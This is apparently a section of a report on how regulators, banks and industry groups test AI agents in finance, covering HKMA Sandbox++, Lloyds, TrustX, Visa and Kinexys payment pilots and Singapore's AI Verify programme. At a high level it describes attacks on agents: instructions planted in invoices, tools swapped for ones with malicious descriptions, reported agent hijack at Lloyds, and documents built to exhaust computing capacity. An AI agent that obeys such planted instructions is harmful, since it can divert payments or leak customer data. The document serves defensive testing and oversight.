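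Regulators who choose projects partly for novelty and complexity will get reports on what new systems can do, and firms competing for a place have a reason to propose something impressive. Banks also gain from announcing successes. A bank that found its agent obeyed 30 of 100 planted instructions would be less likely to publicize the result than one whose chatbot scored 99, even though it would have learned more from the sandbox.

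The regulators can reply that they never offered the sandbox as a certificate, since they disclaim any endorsement and leave the decision to deploy with the firm. They also require every project to include some work on safety. In its *Keynote Speech at ALB Hong Kong Regulatory and Compliance Summit 2026* (2026), HKMA described its guiding principles as "important starting points rather than the destination" and asked what they mean in practice. Trials are one way to find out. A supervisor who has watched 20 banks build these systems is likely to write better rules than one who has only read about them, and supervisors probably learn more from novel projects than from another familiar chatbot.

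The record partly supports this reply. In its April 2025 terms for the second group, the HKMA said it would draw insights from the trials and provide guidance where appropriate. In October 2026 it replaced its 2019 principles on AI with nine new ones under its ART guidance. The Standard reports that the new principles draw on the second group's trials and set more detailed expectations for boards, risk management and transparency. The HKMA would probably have revised the 2019 principles anyway, because they predated the generative AI that banks were testing in the sandbox, but the trials gave it evidence from 20 banks to use in the revision.

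Eddie Yue, the HKMA's chief executive, said that insights from the first group had guided the start of Project Noor, a separate project that aims to produce tools for explaining AI decisions (HKMA, 2025). The Standard reports in *HKMA launches agentic finance panel and AI project Noor* that the FCA, the Saudi Central Bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are also involved, and that they expect a prototype in early 2027. Better explanations would help a bank investigate a wrong decision, but they would not stop an agent from being fooled.

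Guidance on agents is at an earlier stage. In November 2026, the HKMA issued its discussion paper on how banks should govern agents, before the Sandbox++ trials could produce results. Those results may still arrive in time to influence the final framework. The SFC, which helps run Sandbox++, is also writing guidance for AI with greater autonomy. Its chief executive, Julia Leung, considers human review of every intermediate step unrealistic, according to The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026). If people cannot review every step, the SFC will need to know which automatic checks work, which it could learn from a trial that counted the checks' errors.

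The regulators could get that information without a new programme. Every Sandbox++ participant already has to submit a final report, and the terms allow the regulators to modify their requirements during testing. They could ask each firm with an agent to run the same set of attacks and report the results on the same measures. Firms might object that publishing weaknesses would help criminals, but the HKMA could leave out the text of the attacks and the names of the firms, as its first report did with the names of the banks behind individual trials.

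## Trials run by banks and industry groups

Banks and payment firms also test agents without a regulator, either alone or with other firms or a hired tester. These trials are voluntary, and most public accounts of them come from the organisations taking part. The firm that wants to use the agent usually decides whether to release it.

### Joint sign-off at Lloyds

In June 2026, two security managers from Lloyds Banking Group explained how the bank tests its own agents. They spoke at a session run by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, and Infosecurity Magazine reported their remarks. The bank began with uses it considers low-risk and high-value in investments, pensions and customer support. Work in these areas is low-risk only while the agent's powers are small. An agent that explains a pension statement can do limited harm, but one that moves a pension into another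 fund could cost a customer years of savings.

Lloyds registers, controls and tracks all its agents in one internal "marketplace". Specialists from different fields work together on each use, which goes live only when every accountable owner is satisfied that the team has dealt with the risks. In effect, any one owner, such as a compliance officer, can block a launch.

Joint sign-off gives less protection if all five owners rely on the same test report. It can also be slow. If each owner independently objected to 10% of sound agents, 41% of sound agents (1 − 0.9⁵) would be delayed. Written pass marks would reduce both problems, but Infosecurity Magazine's report doesn't mention any.

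Manija Poulatova, who runs security engineering at Lloyds, called identity the biggest question about agents. The bank is trying Microsoft's identity system for work in Microsoft's cloud and Google's for work in Google's, because no supplier covers everything. An agent that worked in both clouds might have two identities, and staff who disabled one could leave the other active. Lloyds eventually wants a single identity model across clouds.

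The bank also requires each tool to be signed, so an agent can call only approved tools and cannot create new ones. This should stop an attacker from substituting a tool with a malicious description, which was the most effective attack route in the DTap tests. A signed tool could still return an invoice that contains a planted instruction.

Lloyds tested its AI agents by attacking them, using OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agents. An OWASP project leader called this the first such exercise in a production environment, though his own team took part in it. Kirsty Montignani, head of security for data and AI at Lloyds, said the bank "did see evidence of agent hijack", meaning that someone other than the operator had gained control of an agent. Few banks publicly admit this. Other banks would learn more if they knew how many attempts the hijack took and whether Lloyds' other controls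 would have stopped the hijacked agent.

Poulatova said people could not test hundreds of agent projects by hand, so Lloyds is experimenting with automated attacks. The bank's customers generate about seven billion log entries a year, or 19 million a day, so even a very low rate of false alarms in monitoring would produce more alerts than reviewers could check.

### TrustX for Finance

The Responsible AI Institute (2026), a non-profit, launched TrustX for Finance on 15 June as a programme for banks to test agents in a shared sandbox before using them. Most public information about its design comes from the institute's press release, which includes plans for the programme and endorsements from executives at U.S. Bank and NatWest, but no test results.

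Participants first classify an agent by four properties: how far it acts without a person (autonomy), what it may decide (authority), how many systems it can affect (reach) and how long it keeps running (persistence). Persistence is a useful addition because an attacker has more time to corrupt an agent that runs for weeks and keeps its notes than one that finishes in ten minutes. However, the four properties leave out how easily staff could reverse the agent's mistakes, which Szpruch and colleagues include in their tiers.

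The banks then test the agent against shared criteria for risk classification, delegated authority, tool access, behaviour while running, audit records and effectiveness of controls. The programme covers agents that banks build or buy, as well as ordinary systems that agents can reach, such as a supplier register. A bank could otherwise overlook the register because it contains no AI, even though a compromised agent could do its worst damage there.

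Each bank takes the resulting evidence to its own approval process, outside assessors and regulators. Nothing in the release gives the institute or the other banks a veto. The institute plans to publish its classification rules and model controls for free. Members get early access to new material, including data that compares them with their peers. Publishing that data without the banks' names would let outsiders see which controls often fail.

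In earlier work, the Responsible AI Institute gave three credentials to a generative AI system at one of the UK's four largest banks. Its *How a Big Four Bank Strengthened GenAI Trust, Efficiency, and Sustainability* praises the bank as a leader in responsible AI without naming it. This raises a question about the institute's independence, because an assessor that promotes its clients has little reason to publicise their failures.

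### The Russian FinTech Association's pilot

In Russia, a group of bank representatives and security specialists tested AI agents in a pilot under the FinTech Association. CNews reported the pilot in January 2026, based on the association's own statement. The group identified typical uses in lending, insurance and IT, including customer support, document analysis, compliance and help for programmers. It also tested a method for measuring the economic benefit of AI.

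The association concluded that Russian language models and software were suitable for building agents. The group proposed changes to products and regulations, and revised a reference architecture, which is a standard plan of the parts an AI platform needs. The association will base future recommendations on this plan. It also stored the results where other members can use them, so that each bank doesn't have to repeat the experiments.

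Security testing is due in the next stage. Swordfish Security observed the pilot, and its co-founder Yuri Sergeev listed corrupted training data and prompts that extract sensitive information among the threats to test. He also mentioned requests designed to exhaust a firm's computing capacity. For example, an attacker might send an agent a document that makes it repeat the same search thousands of times. The bank's other agents could slow down or stop, though no money or data would leave the bank. A limit on tool calls per task would contain this attack.

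The association takes a risk if it agrees on the architecture before testing it against attacks. If later tests show that one agent should not both read outside documents and search private records, the association will have to change its plan, and members that have built on the old plan will have to rebuild. Sergeev's company has a commercial interest in security tests, but he is right that they should come before deployment.

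### Know Your Agent in two payment pilots

Two pilots have tested Know Your Agent checks between companies. Visa, BILL and Billtrust are running one with real money, and J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, Kinexys, ran the other with simulated trades.

BILL sells software for paying invoices, and Billtrust runs portals where suppliers collect payment. Visa announced their joint pilot on 20 October 2026. Many portals require a person to log in or pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out, so staff often type in payments that their company has already approved. In the pilot, a payment goes through these steps:

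- The buyer approves an invoice, and BILL's agent receives a token that stands in for the buyer's card details, with controls that match the approval.
- The agent presents itself to the supplier's portal using Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol.
- Billtrust checks that the agent is registered and lets it in without a separate login.
- The agent pays that invoice, and the firms involved can see the authorisation and the completed payment.

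Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses cryptographic signatures. According to Help Net Security's *Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* (2025), an agent's message can show that the agent intends to buy, show whether the merchant already knows the customer, and include payment details.

This design makes it harder to divert a payment because the agent pays a specific invoice through the supplier's portal and does not need to enter a bank account number. But it relies on the buyer's approval, so it would not catch an invoice that a clerk approved for goods that never arrived.

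The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments* reports that the pilot is already processing transactions. This shows that the parts can work together, but a bank considering the same design would also need to know how many payments failed and how many legitimate ones the checks refused. Daly (2026), in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, illustrates the risk of wrongful refusals by quoting a payments executive who says that a 3 a.m. purchase from a cloud server looks suspicious to a fraud system but is routine for an agent.

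Visa also has a programme for banks to test consumer agents. Banks start with selected merchants in test environments that closely resemble live systems, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and BBVA Show AI Agents Can Pay on Card Rails*.

In November, Kinexys and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card reported on a currency trading test involving a hypothetical company with subsidiaries in London and Frankfurt. When the Frankfurt account fell below €4.5 million, Hyundai Card's agent had to use pounds from London to top it up. iProUP's *JPMorgan prueba agentes de IA que hacen pagos y cambian divisas* reports that the agent compared quotes from three banks, two of them simulated, and could buy up to €800,000.

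Before trading, the Kinexys agent checked the requesting agent's identity and authority, and whether the request fitted a mandate that Hyundai Card had digitally signed. It could then execute the trade, refer it to a person or refuse it. These are three of the four outcomes in SAFR, which J.P. Morgan helped to write.

The system blocked one trade because it would have left the London account below its minimum. A limit on trade size alone could miss such a case, so the check has to calculate the balance after the trade. For example, if the account held £3 million and had to keep £2.5 million, buying €800,000 at €1.15 to the pound would cost about £696,000 and leave only £2.3 million. One blocked trade shows that the rule can work but gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

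Singh also reports in *JPMorgan, Hyundai Card test AI agents that can execute forex deals* that Hyundai Card designed the scenarios and permissions, but Kinexys built both agents and the checks. The test therefore avoided the risk that agents built by two different institutions might interpret the same mandate differently. A stricter test would have Hyundai Card build its own agent and a third party try to deceive both agents. Kinexys and Hyundai Card plan to test several agents together in the first half of 2027, including agents that negotiate with one another. Kinexys executive Wee Kee Toh said accountability was a bigger obstacle than the technology.

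### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, had already tried independent testing in a pilot that began in February 2025. The pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testers. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists three rules: the application had to be live or intended to go live, the test had to cover the whole application, not just its model, and the tester could not be the organisation that built or used the application.

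AI Verify Foundation reports that the testers had little influence over release because 16 of the 17 applications were already live. Few of the applications involved agents. Five came from financial services: a chatbot at the Singapore bank UOB, an email-writing tool at Standard Chartered, an anti-money-laundering assistant from the software company Tookitaki, and two tools for investment research and advice.

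The accounting firm PwC tested the accuracy, consistency and completeness of a UOB chatbot that answers staff questions using public company documents. UOB withheld its real prompts and approved answers because they were confidential, so PwC wrote similar questions and its own answers for ten companies, which UOB reviewed. The tests ran on a separate copy of the chatbot to avoid disrupting other systems. AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025) says the results are only a proxy for how the real tool performs.

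Standard Chartered gave the same tester, PwC, more information. The bank shared the instructions for its tool, which drafts emails to wealthy clients, and PwC turned them into a checklist. But the bank generated the test drafts itself, so PwC could not rule out that it had left out poor ones. AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) reports that contracts and internal reviews took considerable time before testing could start, and that the findings are confidential. The unusual cases were deliberately non-adversarial, so the test did not measure resistance to attack.

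Tookitaki's assistant, FinMate, was the closest of the three to an agent because it chooses and runs tools to answer investigators' questions. The testing firm Resaro tested FinMate's report writing on 400 samples and its chatbot on 300 questions. Some questions were forbidden requests, such as for another customer's personal information or for tips on closing alerts automatically. AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) describes these methods in detail but gives no scores.

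Resaro judged whether FinMate had refused a forbidden request from the text of its response. That would not be enough for an agent that can move money or change records. Resaro did have access to log files, and it concluded that developers should plan for detailed logs from the start. In the pilot's main report, AI Verify Foundation similarly calls checks on intermediate steps a necessity for agents.

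AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), which concerns a customer-service chatbot outside finance, notes that an attack success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. A rate of 8% could be a great improvement on the previous version or much worse than a rival product.

The foundation and IMDA made the programme permanent in July 2025. Each test lasts up to three months and leads to a published case study but does not give regulatory approval, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Later cases relate more closely to agent security. AI Verify Foundation's *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting* covers agents that classify and reconcile financial records. The foundation's *Jingjai* covers an insurance assistant from the technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank. The security firm Vulcan tested the assistant for data leaks and hostile prompts.

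### Who should test

The choice of tester involves a trade-off, because the people with the best access to an agent are usually the least independent.

| | The bank's own staff | A group of banks | An outside firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weakest, because the testers and the agent's owner share an employer | Better, though members may go easy on one another | Strongest, though the firm may want more work from the bank |
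| Access to systems | Can include live systems, instructions and logs | Usually a shared sandbox, without each bank's older systems | Whatever the bank agrees to provide |
| Confidentiality | Weaknesses stay inside the bank | Competitors may see them | Depends on contracts, which take time to agree |
| Publication of failures | At the bank's discretion | Often limited to members | Methods are often public, but findings may stay confidential |

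Outside testers in the Singapore programme have a particular incentive to soften their criticism, because the programme is partly meant to help them meet potential customers. A bank that chooses its own tester can also choose a lenient one. AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* reports that participants in the 2025 pilot asked for accreditation of testers and for common standards, so that two testers would reach the same result on the same system.

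Using two testers on one agent can also help a bank estimate what both have missed. If one finds a weaknesses, the other finds b, and c appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

N ≈ (a × b) ÷ c

With 12 weaknesses on one list, 10 on the other and 6 on both, the estimated total is 20. The testers have found 16 different weaknesses between them, so about four probably remain. The method assumes that the testers search independently and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. If both use the same automated tool, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

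Outside testing takes too much work to use on every agent. The UOB and Standard Chartered tests each took about 600 hours, including the banks' own time, without any attack testing. At that rate, testing 200 agents once would take 120,000 hours, or about 70 people working for a year, and many of the agents would change before the tests were finished. Tookitaki's test took only about 150 hours, partly because Resaro could run much of it automatically.

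A bank's own staff should do the routine tests and the retests after each change. Outside testers are worth paying for when an agent can move money, release sensitive data or make decisions about customers. They should choose the attacks, run the agent themselves and inspect the affected systems afterwards. A realistic copy of those systems with invented data would let them do this without exposing customers. Groups of banks are better suited to sharing attacks, since a planted instruction that fools one bank's invoice agent may well fool another's.

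Banks have good reasons to keep a weakness secret until they fix it, but much weaker reasons afterward. Useful lessons may currently reach only a few people. For example, KASIKORN Business Technology Group and Vulcan invited executives to a closed, off-the-record meeting in April 2026, where a speaker would discuss findings from tests before a large deployment in Thailand. The contract for a test could instead require the bank to publish the number of attacks, the success rate and the main causes within, say, six months. The parties need to agree on this before anyone sees the results.

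None of these arrangements lets an outside tester stop a release. That is reasonable, because the bank is legally responsible and knows its business better. But a bank could give the tester's findings the same standing as an objection from one of Lloyds' accountable owners. An agent with a serious unfixed weakness could then go live only if a named executive recorded why they accepted the risk.
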